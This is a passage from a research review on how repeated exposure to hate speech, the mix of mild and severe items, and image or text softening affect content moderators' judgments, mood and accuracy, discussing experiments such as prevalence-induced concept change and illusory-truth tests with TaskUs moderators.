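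The participants' own reports are also inconclusive. Those who had read hateful comments rated their empathy for the injured men at 3.23 on average, against 3.55 in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was nearly half a standard deviation, and an experiment with 15 people per group would miss a true difference of that size about three times out of four.

Participants in the scanner did not judge whether comments were offensive or should be removed. Pluta and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts, and mention a long-term study of video games in which an immediate drop in empathy did not persist. If the effect did last, it could matter for rules that depend on intent. They cite an experiment in which disrupting the same brain region made people less able to consider beliefs and intentions in moral judgments. A moderator with that problem might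 be too harsh on a clumsy joke and too lenient on a veiled threat, so the brain result is not a reason to expect leniency in particular.

### Later statements seem milder, repeated ones do not

*When Hatred Becomes Mundane* (Langenkamp, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, points to a different pattern. Langenkamp used the moral-repetition design with offensive statements. Participants in the United States rated familiar and new statements, mixed in random order, on a seven-point scale from "not at all offensive" to "extremely offensive."

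Repeated statements did not get milder ratings than new ones. This conflicts with the experiments on headlines, but the moral-repetition effect is small enough that a study could miss it. Judging whether a remark is offensive also differs from judging whether an act is unethical. In one of the thesis's studies, Langenkamp also asked about earlier exposure to hate speech and found no relationship with the ratings, whereas the Polish surveys did find one.

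But participants rated statements later in the sequence as less offensive than earlier ones. The order was random, so the later statements were not milder in themselves. A general decline like this would not show up in the comparison of familiar and new statements.

It could reflect desensitization to hate speech of any kind. It could also reflect fatigue, since participants who read one insult after another may get bored and stop paying attention.

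Participants may instead have recalibrated the scale. Someone who first reads that the members of a group are dumb might rate the remark 6 out of 7. If they then read that the members of another group should die, they can rate this only one point higher. They might then give the next insult about intelligence a 4 to separate it more clearly from the call for murder, even though their opinion of such insults has not changed.

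The explanations make different predictions about decisions, and about what would happen after a break:

| Explanation | What changes | Decisions to remove posts | After a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General desensitization | The reaction to hate speech | Fewer, if people go by feeling | The change lasts, at least for a while |
| Fatigue | Attention and effort | More mistakes, or the same answer every time | The change disappears |
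| Recalibrated scale | The meaning of the numbers | No change | The change lasts as long as people remember the range of items |

Langenkamp's ratings fit all three explanations. To tell these apart, researchers could give a comparison group an equally long task with harmless statements before both groups rate the same hate speech. If fatigue were the cause, both groups' ratings would fall. Researchers could also ask for a decision along with the rating.

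### Lower ratings and more deletions

In 2019, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented social media posts each (*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 2025). The posts ranged from a remark that women are just different from men to a statement that women should be killed. Participants both rated how offensive and hateful each post was on five-point scales and chose what should happen to the post and its sender, with options including deletion.

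Participants rated the second through eighth posts as less offensive and less hateful than the first, but they were more inclined to delete them.

Participants rated hate speech as less offensive over time but deleted more of it, so a falling offensiveness rating isn't a reliable sign of leniency. General desensitization should have led to fewer deletions. Fatigue might lead to more if tired participants kept ticking the same box, but it doesn't obviously favor deletion over doing nothing. A recalibrated scale explains the lower ratings well, but something else must have increased deletions, perhaps a growing sense that hate speech is a problem. In signal detection terms, the thresholds between points on the rating scale rose while the threshold for removal fell. If moderators behave as these participants did, a researcher who recorded only their ratings would wrongly conclude that they were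 becoming more lenient.

Another part of the experiment shows that offensiveness ratings can fall for reasons other than exposure. Before the first post, some participants read an introduction about government plans to regulate offensive content, and others read one about civil liberties groups campaigning against censorship. Munzert and colleagues expected the first to make posts seem worse, but both lowered offensiveness ratings by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral introduction. The researchers suggest that any mention of the issue reminded people of real hate speech, which made the posts look less extreme. Few of the participants' preferred sanctions changed.

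### Less tolerance after reading hateful posts

Munzert and colleagues also tested whether rating hateful posts changes people's views on free speech. They randomly assigned participants to answer questions about free speech either before or after they rated the eight posts. Those who had already rated the posts were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express unpopular opinions that others find deeply offensive. (The paper prints this as 0.08 percentage points, but the way it reports its other results suggests that 8 is meant.)

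Support for an internet without government censorship also fell, by about 4 points. That result is less certain because it came entirely from the German participants, and a Bayesian analysis of the combined data favored no effect by more than four to one. In Germany, agreement with an anti-Muslim statement fell by about 5 points, whereas prejudice rose in the Polish experiments. The German participants may have become less prejudiced, or only more aware that such statements are socially unacceptable.

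The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict. The Polish students encountered hate speech incidentally while evaluating web pages, and the listeners did so while evaluating software. Munzert and colleagues asked participants to judge posts, which draws attention to hate speech as a problem. Moderators also judge posts, so a tendency to become less tolerant may be more relevant to them than the Polish results are. But participants saw only eight posts, far fewer than moderators see, and the finding concerns views about free speech in general rather than decisions about individual posts.

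A similar experiment found no such effect. *Hate Speech versus Free Speech* randomly assigned 1,045 Germans to view and rate hate speech against political groups, to read factual information about climate change or LGBTQIA+ rights, or to see nothing.

 

Exposure to hate speech did not significantly change people's views on regulating speech. Those who found the posts more uncivil favored stronger action, but this difference between people is not an effect of exposure. The targets of the posts may matter, since participants in the experiment by Munzert and colleagues judged attacks on political camps less harshly than attacks on women or Muslim immigrants.

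### Two months of online hate in Austria

Outside the laboratory, people seem to get used to some kinds of hate but not others. Meerson, Koban and Matthes (2025), in *Too much of what?*, surveyed people in Austria aged 16 and over in the summer of 2023 and again about two months later. They distinguished incivility (such as vulgar language or a harsh tone), intolerance (discriminatory or exclusionary statements) and threats.

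Barr reports, in a summary for the University of Vienna, that people who encountered incivility more often became less supportive of moderating it. Support for action against intolerance and threats stayed high even among people who often saw them. People who encountered any of these three kinds of hate more often were also more likely to respond directly, with a comment or a private message.

Frequent exposure apparently did not change how severe people thought the hate was. (The summary uses the word "prevalence," but the researchers set out to measure severity.) People reported posts mainly when they considered the hate especially severe. Reporting is the closest that ordinary users come to a moderator's decision.

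A two-wave survey is better evidence than a one-time survey because researchers can relate earlier exposure to later attitudes, but it still cannot rule out other causes. For example, people who argue with strangers online attract more abuse and would be more likely to reply to it regardless of earlier exposure.

The decline in support for moderating incivility also may not reflect worse judgment. Someone who sees a lot of swearing may reasonably decide that it does little harm and that platforms should leave it alone. But milder material matters most for moderators, because few people hesitate over a death threat, while a small change in how someone regards rudeness could change many decisions about borderline posts.

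### Targets and onlookers

Most of this research concerns people who see hate directed at others. Repetition could dull their reactions but sharpen those of the people targeted. Someone who reads a hundred insults about another group and comes to no harm may conclude that the insults are harmless. A target has no reason to draw that conclusion, and each new insult may be a warning of worse to come.

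Park, Kim and Kim (2023), in *SEM analysis of agreement with regulating online hate speech*, surveyed 1,000 South Korean internet users. Respondents who had been targeted more frequently tended to see greater social harm in hate speech and want stricter regulation, though both correlations were weak (0.08 and 0.13). The researchers did not ask how often people had merely witnessed hate speech, so the survey cannot show whether onlookers differ from targets. People who are sensitive to hate speech may also be more likely to remember an attack and report it.

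Munzert and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants who said they had been targets of hate speech, or had witnessed it online, were no more likely than others to choose sanctions. Park and colleagues asked about regulation in general, while Munzert and colleagues asked about particular posts, so having been a target may affect people's views on policy more than their decisions about individual posts.

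The third experiment on reclaimed slurs tested people whom the slurs target. Puchała and colleagues played recordings to 181 gay people in Poland and measured their mood before and after. Reclaimed slurs lowered listeners' mood about as much as ordinary hate speech did, and hearing reclaimed slurs first did not reduce the effect of the ordinary insults that followed. These results are evidence of distress, but they don't show whether the listeners' standards for what counts as offensive had changed.

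A moderator is usually an onlooker to hate speech, but a gay moderator who reviews homophobic posts is in some sense also a target. Exposure might shift that moderator's threshold for judging a post hateful in one direction for posts about gay people and in the other for posts about everyone else.

Exposure to hate speech can also change a group by driving some people away. Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler (2025), in *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, surveyed 602 players aged 13 to 25, of whom 82% had witnessed hate-based harassment and 38% had been victims of it. Players who were not targets accepted hate more readily, and the researchers suggest that these players may increasingly be the ones who remain and set the tone. A moderation team's decisions could become more lenient in the same way if the people who find hate speech hardest to bear resign first, even if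 no individual moderator's views change.

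## Experiments that change the mix of mild and severe material

The mix of items in a queue can shift a reviewer's threshold without any emotional change, because people judge each item partly against the others they have seen. Psychologists have shown this with colored dots, which don't cause emotional numbing. Changing the mix can move the threshold in either direction, depending largely on whether people are told if their answers were right.

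### The range-frequency model

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that a judgment depends on where an item falls between the mildest and most severe items around it, and on how many of those items are milder:

judgment = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank

*Theories of contextual judgement* gives formulas for both parts:

position in the range = (s − min) / (max − min)

rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

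Here s is the item's severity, min and max are the lowest and highest severities in the set, r is the item's rank from mildest to most severe, and N is the number of items. Both parts go from 0 to 1. Experiments suggest that the weight w is about 0.5, so the two parts count about equally.

The table applies the model to an item of severity 5 in three queues:

| Severities in the queue | Position in the range | Rank | Judgment of the 5 |
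|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 21 | 4/20 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.50 |

The top two queues have the same extremes, so the 5 has the same position in the range in both and differs only in rank. In the bottom queue, a single very severe item stretches the range and makes the 5 seem milder, although four of the other five items are milder than the 5.

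Suppose a reviewer removes anything that scores at least 0.5. In the mostly mild queue, the reviewer removes the 5 and the 9 but not the 4, which scores 0.49. In the mostly severe queue, the reviewer leaves the 5 up and starts removing at the 6, which scores 0.51. The reviewer has become more lenient but removes four of the six items instead of two, so a manager who looked only at the removal rate would think the reviewer had become stricter.

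The model has no rule for which earlier items count. If only the last few count, a morning of severe material might no longer affect a moderator's judgments by the afternoon. If the worst thing the moderator has ever seen sets the top of the range, one video could affect those judgments for years.

### When threats and unethical proposals become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people's judgments change when the things they are looking for become rarer. In seven studies, Harvard students judged whether each item in a long series belonged to a category. The researchers changed the share of clear examples partway through for some students and kept it constant for others.

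| Material and condition | Students | Share of target items | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: blue or not | 21 | 50% to 6% | Wider |
| Dots, with a warning that blue would become rarer | 39 | 50% to 6% | Wider |
| Dots, with some students told or paid to be consistent | 91 | 50% to 6% | Wider |
| Dots, with a gradual or sudden drop | 37 | 50% to 6% | Wider |
| Dots, with blue becoming more common | 22 | 6% to 50% | Narrower |
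| Faces: threat or not | 48 | 50% to 6% | Wider |
| Research proposals: approve or reject | 84 | 33% to 4% | Wider |

*The numbers of students include the comparison groups, for whom the mix stayed constant.*

The study of faces used computer-generated images that ranged from very threatening to not very threatening. When threatening faces became rare, students began to call some ambiguous faces threats, which they would not have done earlier. Students who saw a constant mix were as likely to call a given face a threat at the end as at the beginning.

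Judging the research proposals was closer to moderation because students read a text and decided whether to allow what it described. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. Students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

Levari and colleagues report the shifts as curves and regression coefficients (4.84 for faces and 5.10 for proposals, both clearly different from zero). These coefficients do not translate directly into the percentage of borderline items that changed category. They also could not calculate d′, because whether a face is threatening has no objectively correct answer.

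According to the paper's abstract, the effect occurred even when people were warned about it and paid to resist it, but the researchers tested warnings and payment only with dots. The payment, a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students, may have helped somewhat. The coefficient was 15.3 for students offered the bonus, 22.0 for those given no special instructions, and 27.8 for those asked to be consistent but not paid. With 91 students across four groups, these differences are weak evidence about how much payment or instructions matter.

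Some moderators face the opposite change, in which severe items become more common. This paper's evidence that such a change makes people more lenient comes from an experiment in which 22 students looked at dots.

Later research suggests the effect is not universal. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe experiments in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger note that some people, particularly older adults, do not show it.

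### Feedback can reverse the effect

Older research found that people become less likely to report something when it is rare. In a simulated airport screening task, for example, people missed a much larger share of the guns and knives when 2% of bags contained them than when 50% did.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated why the two sets of results conflict. They had 51 people classify dots with and without immediate feedback as the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, and fewer when they did. In a pilot experiment, the shift with feedback was about twice as large as the shift without it (1.2 against 0.6 standard deviations).

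In a second experiment, 48 people distinguished rounded shapes from bumpy ones. They worked from written definitions and examples, as moderators do. When rounded shapes became rare, people without feedback still began to count more shapes as rounded, but only if they had not already done the task with feedback. People who started with feedback stayed cautious after it stopped.

Lyu and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of how well people distinguish two categories, by treating the midpoint of each scale as the true boundary. The threshold moved clearly, while d′ changed little. In some conditions of the second experiment, however, d′ fell, for example from 2.59 to 2.33, so a change in the mix can also make people somewhat worse at telling the categories apart.

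The researchers suggest that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people notice they are saying "yes" less often, suspect they have become too strict about what counts, and start saying "yes" to doubtful items. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say "yes" less often. The second response is the sensible one if false alarms and misses are equally bad.

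The widening without feedback is also the less reliable of the two results. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study of skin lesion images. With feedback, low prevalence made people more cautious about calling lesions diseased, as expected. Without feedback, they shifted only weakly toward calling more lesions diseased, and the shift was not statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues also cite a fingerprint-matching study in which prevalence had no effect without feedback.

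A change in the queue may affect a moderator who scans a long video for a few seconds of violence differently from one who decides whether a single comment is abusive, because the first task is visual search and the second is classification. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 outcomes from search experiments, larger differences in prevalence led to larger shifts in the threshold, and feedback made the shifts larger.

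Moderators are somewhere between the two feedback conditions, because they get some coaching but no one tells them the right answer after every post. Lyu and colleagues say that researchers do not know how delayed or incomplete feedback, which is the kind most moderators get, affects people's thresholds.

### Competing explanations

The range-frequency model explains well why the category widens when people get no feedback. As severe items become rarer, a borderline item's rank rises, so it seems worse. The model also implies that adding a more extreme item should offset this by stretching the range. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari tested that prediction in 2022 and found that extending the range of the rarer category reduced or eliminated the effect. An occasional atrocity in a mild queue might therefore keep a reviewer from becoming too strict.

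Another explanation, criterion-setting theory, is that the threshold moves a little after each item in response to what the person has just seen and decided. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two experiments with colors in which this theory and the range-frequency model both predicted the size and timing of the shift. The researchers also asked people to judge how similar colors were, without naming a category. The mix of colors affected these judgments too, which suggests that context can change how items seem as well as which label people choose.

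The range-frequency model predicts that moderators who see severe material without having to judge it, such as graphic videos in training, will then be more lenient on borderline posts, provided that material counts as part of the context. The explanation based on counting one's own "yes" answers predicts no change, because the moderators made no decisions about the material.

### Judging crimes after worse crimes

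Experiments on criminal offences test more directly whether severe cases make a later case seem milder. Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, gave 152 Spanish students five short case descriptions. For each offence, the students chose a prison term from seven options within the legal range for that offence. The fifth case was always the same violent robbery, which had a legal range of 12 to 36 months.

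Half of the students had first set sentences for four severe offences, including negligent homicide and the sexual exploitation of minors. The other half had set sentences for four milder ones, such as threats and a road safety offence. Students who had seen the severe cases were more likely to give the robber 12 or 16 months and less likely to give him 32 or 36.

This result is the opposite of anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to numbers they have recently considered. The students in the severe group had just been choosing among longer sentences, so anchoring should have led them to punish the robber more.

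Months in prison also have a fixed meaning, unlike points on a scale of offensiveness. That makes it harder to explain the result as students using the scale differently while thinking just as badly of the crime. But part of the result could still come from students wanting to vary their answers. A student who had picked options near the top of the legal range for four severe crimes might have picked a lower one next for balance.

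The experiment had no group that judged the robbery by itself, so it cannot show whether severe cases reduced the sentence, mild cases increased it, or both. It also used only one target offence. Rodríguez and Blanco did not test judges, whose training and sentencing rules might limit the effect.

*Sentencing, severity, and social norms* (2013) reports that people judged the same sentence to be about four times as strict when it was the second longest of those under consideration as when it was the fifth longest. The effect is large, but people were judging how harsh a punishment seemed, not whether an act broke a rule.

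In another of the paper's studies, people believed on average that 84% of others illegally downloaded more software than they did. How serious they considered their own downloading depended on where they thought they ranked, rather than on how much they downloaded. If the same is true of other offenses, a moderator's judgments could depend on their beliefs about what is common online as well as on the posts they review. However, the study did not manipulate participants' beliefs about their rank, and people have an obvious motive to excuse their own behavior.

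### Predictions for moderation queues

If moderators judge each post against the others in their queue, a queue full of severe material should make them more lenient on borderline posts, and a queue with the worst material filtered out should make them stricter. The effect of automated filtering would then depend on which posts the software removes from the queue.

In the table's mostly mild queue, if software deletes the 9 before anyone sees it, the 5 becomes the worst item left and its score rises from 0.65 to 1. In the mostly severe queue, if software approves the 1, the 5 becomes the mildest item and its score falls from 0.35 to 0. Real changes would be much smaller, since moderators remember other posts and have a written policy. But the model still predicts that human reviewers will become more lenient when a company such as Meta uses software to remove trivial reports from the queue,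 and stricter when software deletes the worst posts.

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of severe posts in a moderation queue and compared decisions about the same borderline posts. The closest test comes from medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on a platform where users compete for prizes by labeling images. The 290 participants were asked to identify cancerous blood cells.

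One-third of the images came with feedback, and the researchers varied the percentage of those that showed cancerous cells. In every condition, 20% of the other images did. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

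People therefore became more willing to flag doubtful cells when they saw more cancerous ones, which is the opposite of a contrast effect. The overall share of cancerous images rose only from 20% to 30%, so the feedback may have mattered more than the mix. Epping and colleagues mention content policy violations as another rare event that people label, but did not test them. If their result applies to moderation, a company could change its reviewers' thresholds by choosing different training and audit examples, even if the posts in the queue stayed the same.

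There is a little evidence of contrast in text labeling. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported tending to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's impression, but the paper also cites research that found order effects in the labeling of hate speech and offensive language. The German and American experiment on hate speech showed, however, that lower scores need not lead to fewer removals.

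Researchers could test whether contrast or emotional desensitization makes experienced moderators lenient by moving them from a severe queue to a mild one and having them judge the same borderline posts before and after the move. If contrast is the cause, they should become stricter as they start comparing posts with the milder queue. If desensitization is the cause, they should stay lenient until their emotional reactions recover, which could take much longer.

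## Experiments with working moderators and simulated moderation

None of the experiments described so far tested working moderators. Researchers have run a few that did, and several more in which members of the public did a moderator's task for an hour or less. Most of these were mainly about belief or mood rather than decisions. But some softened images or text before people judged them, which helps to show whether people also judge material more leniently when it feels milder.

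### Moderators who had seen a headline before

The illusory-truth effect could be a particular problem for people who review misinformation, since they may start to believe the false claims they keep seeing. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested for the effect among employees of TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. The 199 moderators in the first experiment worked in South and Southeast Asia, mostly in India and the Philippines. They had worked for the company for at least three months and took part during a shift.

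The researchers used 48 headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false. Each moderator first rated how interesting 16 randomly chosen headlines were, eight true and eight false. After completing some questionnaires, the moderators rated the accuracy of all 48 on a six-point scale.

They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Lin and colleagues describe this as a 7.1% increase in belief, which is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 3.2 percentage points, or 0.10 points on the six-point scale.

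Repetition raised ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, the moderators' threshold for calling a headline false seems to have risen, while their ability to tell true from false stayed about the same. A moderator who removed every headline that seemed false would therefore miss more false headlines the second time, but would wrongly remove fewer true ones.

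Repetition affected moderators about as much as it affected other people. When Lin and colleagues ran the experiment with the general public, repetition raised ratings of false headlines by 0.11 points in India and 0.12 in the Philippines. Adjusting the moderators' results for job experience and other characteristics made almost no difference.

### Judging accuracy at first sight

The experiments with the public, which had 997 participants in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, also tested a remedy: asking some participants to rate how accurate the first 16 headlines were instead of how interesting. To this group, repeated false headlines seemed no truer than new ones, and in the Philippines they seemed slightly less true.

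Lin and colleagues then tested the remedy on 239 TaskUs moderators who had not taken part before. Among the 134 who first rated interest, repetition raised ratings of false headlines by 0.09 points. Among the 105 who first rated accuracy, the effect of repetition was 0.15 points lower, which was enough to remove it. The 0.15-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28.

Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the survey software did not record which group they were in. If the researchers assigned people evenly and dropout was equally common in both groups, a split as uneven as 134 to 105 would occur by chance only about one time in 15. More people may therefore have quit the accuracy group, and those who quit may have been less careful. But the remedy also worked in the two public samples, where the researchers found no sign of uneven dropout, so it probably works for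 moderators too.

The success of the remedy makes the first experiment harder to apply to real moderation. Moderators do not rate posts for interest. Those who check claims against a misinformation policy are already thinking about accuracy and may need no reminder, but those looking for nudity or slurs probably aren't, and could absorb false claims. Those beliefs would rarely affect their labels, because the rules on nudity and slurs do not depend on whether a post is true. They could still matter to the moderators themselves, some of whom have reportedly come to believe conspiracy theories they saw in their queues.

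Corrections from a supervisor might also protect moderators. In *Systematic review and meta-Analysis of the Evidence for an Illusory Truth Effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues estimate that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.43 standard deviations when people get no hint about what is true. In experiments where people later got feedback that certain statements were false, repetition lowered the perceived truth of those statements by 0.90 standard deviations. Labeling statements as false did not reliably reduce the illusory truth effect. There were only seven estimates for delayed feedback and five for labels.

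The TaskUs experiments measured whether participants believed headlines, not whether they judged them harmful or thought they should be removed. Belief is closely tied to how a moderator labels misinformation, but it may have no connection to how they label violence or hate speech. The experiments also do not show that thinking about accuracy stops moral judgments from softening, a question that Orchinik and colleagues left open.

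The moderators had also seen each repeated headline only once before, earlier in the same session. On the job, a moderator might see the same false claim hundreds of times over several months, and the effect could grow with each viewing or level off early. All the headlines were about COVID-19, on which many people already had firm opinions.

TaskUs recruited the participants and employed four of the eight authors, and a fifth worked at Google. A moderation company has an interest in finding that a problem has a cheap solution. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance and published their data and code, which limits how much that interest could have affected the results. Employees who took a test for their employer during a shift may still have been more careful than usual.

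### Blurred and grayscale images

Blurring an image or removing its color should make it less upsetting without changing whether it breaks the rules. If moderators judge partly by how an image makes them feel, they should judge the altered images more leniently. Researchers tested these filters mainly to protect moderators' well-being, but some also recorded accuracy.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), studied Google moderators working on live review queues. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either grayscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. They could switch back to the original when they needed to. Grayscale improved positive mood, while blurring irritated people and reduced positive mood. Neither changed negative mood.

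Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so the change in mood could also reflect the novelty of the tool or anything else that differed between the two periods. Later papers disagree about the effect on moderators' decisions. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites the experiment as evidence that blur reduces accuracy, but adds that moderators still flagged the most violent images effectively in grayscale. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on softening hateful text, cites it as evidence that neither change harmed performance.

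Das and colleagues ran an experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker sorted nine images into sex and nudity, graphic content, safe content or "other". The researchers compared unblurred images with five blurred displays. Two had a fixed blur, one medium and one strong. The other three started with the strong blur, but workers could adjust it with a slider in one, click to reveal small areas permanently in another, and hover the mouse to reveal them temporarily in the third.

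| Display | Accuracy compared with unblurred images (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 |
| Slider | −4.5 |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 |

Accuracy with the three adjustable displays did not differ significantly from accuracy with unblurred images. Workers took about the same time with all six displays.

The benefits for well-being were modest. Positive mood was higher with the slider than with unblurred images, but negative mood did not differ. Of the workers who used the hover display, 18% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by the work, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. These answers were guesses about how the job would feel, based on nine images, three of which were harmless.

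Accuracy probably fell under fixed blur because people could not see what was in the images. The adjustable displays are a better test of whether a gentler experience makes people more lenient, and accuracy did not clearly fall with them. But Das and colleagues had discarded images that were hard to categorize, and a small shift in someone's threshold would change few decisions about the clear cases that remained.

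### A simulated moderation shift

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) used a task much more like moderators' actual work. Participants read rules based on Facebook's community standards and answered six practice questions. Those who got more than two wrong could not continue. The rest looked at 32 images and decided whether each broke the rules. For each image they judged to break them, they chose a reason from a list that included torture, self-injury and hate speech.

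Fourteen of the images were clear violations, which more than 93% of people in pilot tests had flagged. Another ten were disturbing but debatable, such as a knife held to someone's neck with no visible wound. Five more, such as a soldier on a stretcher with no visible injuries, were open to a darker interpretation but broke no rule, and three were neutral. Fourteen real moderators reviewed the task and thought it accurately reflected their work.

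Participants reported their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever they had what psychologists call an intrusion, an involuntary memory of one of the images.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people in the United States to see the images unmodified, blurred or in grayscale. The task increased anxiety and worsened mood by similar amounts in all three groups. The mood and anxiety data were 17 to 25 times as likely if the format made no difference as if it did. Intrusions were no less common among people who saw blurred or grayscale images.

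In the second study, 365 people chose their own image format, as Facebook's moderators can. About 70% chose the unmodified images, and half of those said they wanted to make accurate decisions. Compared with this group, people who chose blur or grayscale had similar changes in mood and anxiety and about as many intrusions (8.8 on average, against 9.2), but they found their intrusions more distressing. Most of them still believed that their choice had made the images less upsetting.

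The second study is weaker evidence that softening fails. People who are easily upset are probably more likely to choose softened images, and they might have felt worse without them. The first study does not have this problem, because it randomly assigned what people saw.

Lewitzka and colleagues also checked the accuracy of participants' decisions, though they had not originally planned to. In the first study, participants correctly flagged an average of 13.56 of the 14 clear violations when the images were unmodified, 13.45 when blurred and 13.43 when in grayscale. The second study had similar results.

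This check could hardly have detected a shift toward leniency, because the researchers had already excluded people who missed more than three of the 14 violations and had chosen images that people judged similarly in every format. The check left out the ten debatable images, which would be more informative about thresholds.

### Why the findings on blur and grayscale differ

The studies disagree less about fixed blur and mood than they first seem to. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, in the experiment by Das and colleagues, workers who saw a fixed blur were in no better mood than those who saw unblurred images. Positive mood improved only for workers who could control the blur with a slider. In the simulated task, people made at most one choice for all 32 images, which may have given them little sense of control.

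Expectations may explain why grayscale seemed to help Google's moderators. They had already spent two weeks with ordinary images, so they could compare the two formats and may have guessed that grayscale was supposed to help. In the first simulated study, each person saw only one format and had no reason to expect a benefit. Google's moderators also reported on two weeks of work, while participants in the simulation reported on a single short session.

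Lewitzka and colleagues also suggest that people imagine the details that blurring hides. Participants who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into this, averaging 3.76 out of a maximum of 4. Someone who sees a blurred person lying on the ground may picture a corpse when the person is only asleep. This could explain why blurring did not help, but the researchers did not test it directly.

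The two experiments also had different results for accuracy, probably because their blurs differed in strength. Das and colleagues used fixed blur levels that hid important details. Lewitzka and colleagues adjusted the blur, or replaced the image, until pilot participants could identify what each image showed. A blur weak enough to allow accurate decisions may be too weak to protect viewers.

### Imaginary bulletproof glass

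Some guides for journalists who handle traumatic footage recommend imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested this advice with a version of the same simulated task. Half of their 202 participants had to imagine the glass and got three reminders as they worked.

Imagining the glass did not reduce anxiety or improve mood. Participants who imagined it averaged 9.4 intrusions, compared with 9.9 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their intrusions were somewhat less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive, but not significantly less distressing.

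Participants who thought the glass had helped became more anxious during the task than those who thought it had not. McDonough and colleagues suggest that people who are more sensitive to graphic images may have been more eager to believe the glass worked. Together with the results for blur and grayscale, this is a reason to be careful with moderators' own accounts of how the work affects them, because people who can misjudge whether a tool has calmed them may also be wrong about whether the job has numbed them.

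### Softening hateful text

Researchers can soften the wording of text comments and then ask people both how severe a comment seems and whether it should be removed. Park and colleagues had 80 people in South Korea moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. Only 11 participants had moderated before, in settings such as Facebook groups and YouTube channels.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments. Another saw comments with a gray box hiding the target, such as "women." A third saw comments that a language model had made milder, for example by changing a country's "downfall" to an "embarrassing moment." The last group saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

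| Version | Severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 7% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals available | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 13% | 25.2 |

*The figures for harmless comments follow from the two columns before them, because half of the comments were hateful. Rounding could change them by a point or two.*

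All three changes made hateful comments seem significantly less severe, but only the group with hidden targets deleted fewer of them than the group that saw the originals. The differences in deletions were not statistically significant. These results don't suggest that lower perceived severity leads directly to leniency. The German and American experiment on hate speech found a similar gap between ratings and deletions.

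People who could reveal the originals deleted 9 percentage points more of the hateful comments than people who saw only the originals, but also about 9 points more of the harmless ones. They seem to have been stricter, rather than better at telling the two apart, although Park and colleagues describe the higher deletion rate in the last two groups as a slight improvement.

None of these differences is reliable, however. People varied so much that comparisons between groups of 20 could consistently detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more in the share of hateful comments deleted. Among those who saw the original comments, one person deleted 5% of the hateful ones and another deleted 98%, although everyone had received the same definition of hate speech. Because of this variation, a study comparing new moderators with experienced ones would need a very large sample to find a modest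 effect of exposure. Testing the same people repeatedly would be much more efficient.

Softened wording also slowed people down by about eight minutes, or more than 40%. The extra time may have made their decisions more careful and offset any leniency from the milder wording. The delay would also be expensive for a company with long queues.

As with the images, softening the wording did not protect people's mood. All four groups felt much worse and more tired after the task, with no significant differences between them. Yet 75% of the people who saw only softened wording said it had helped protect their well-being.

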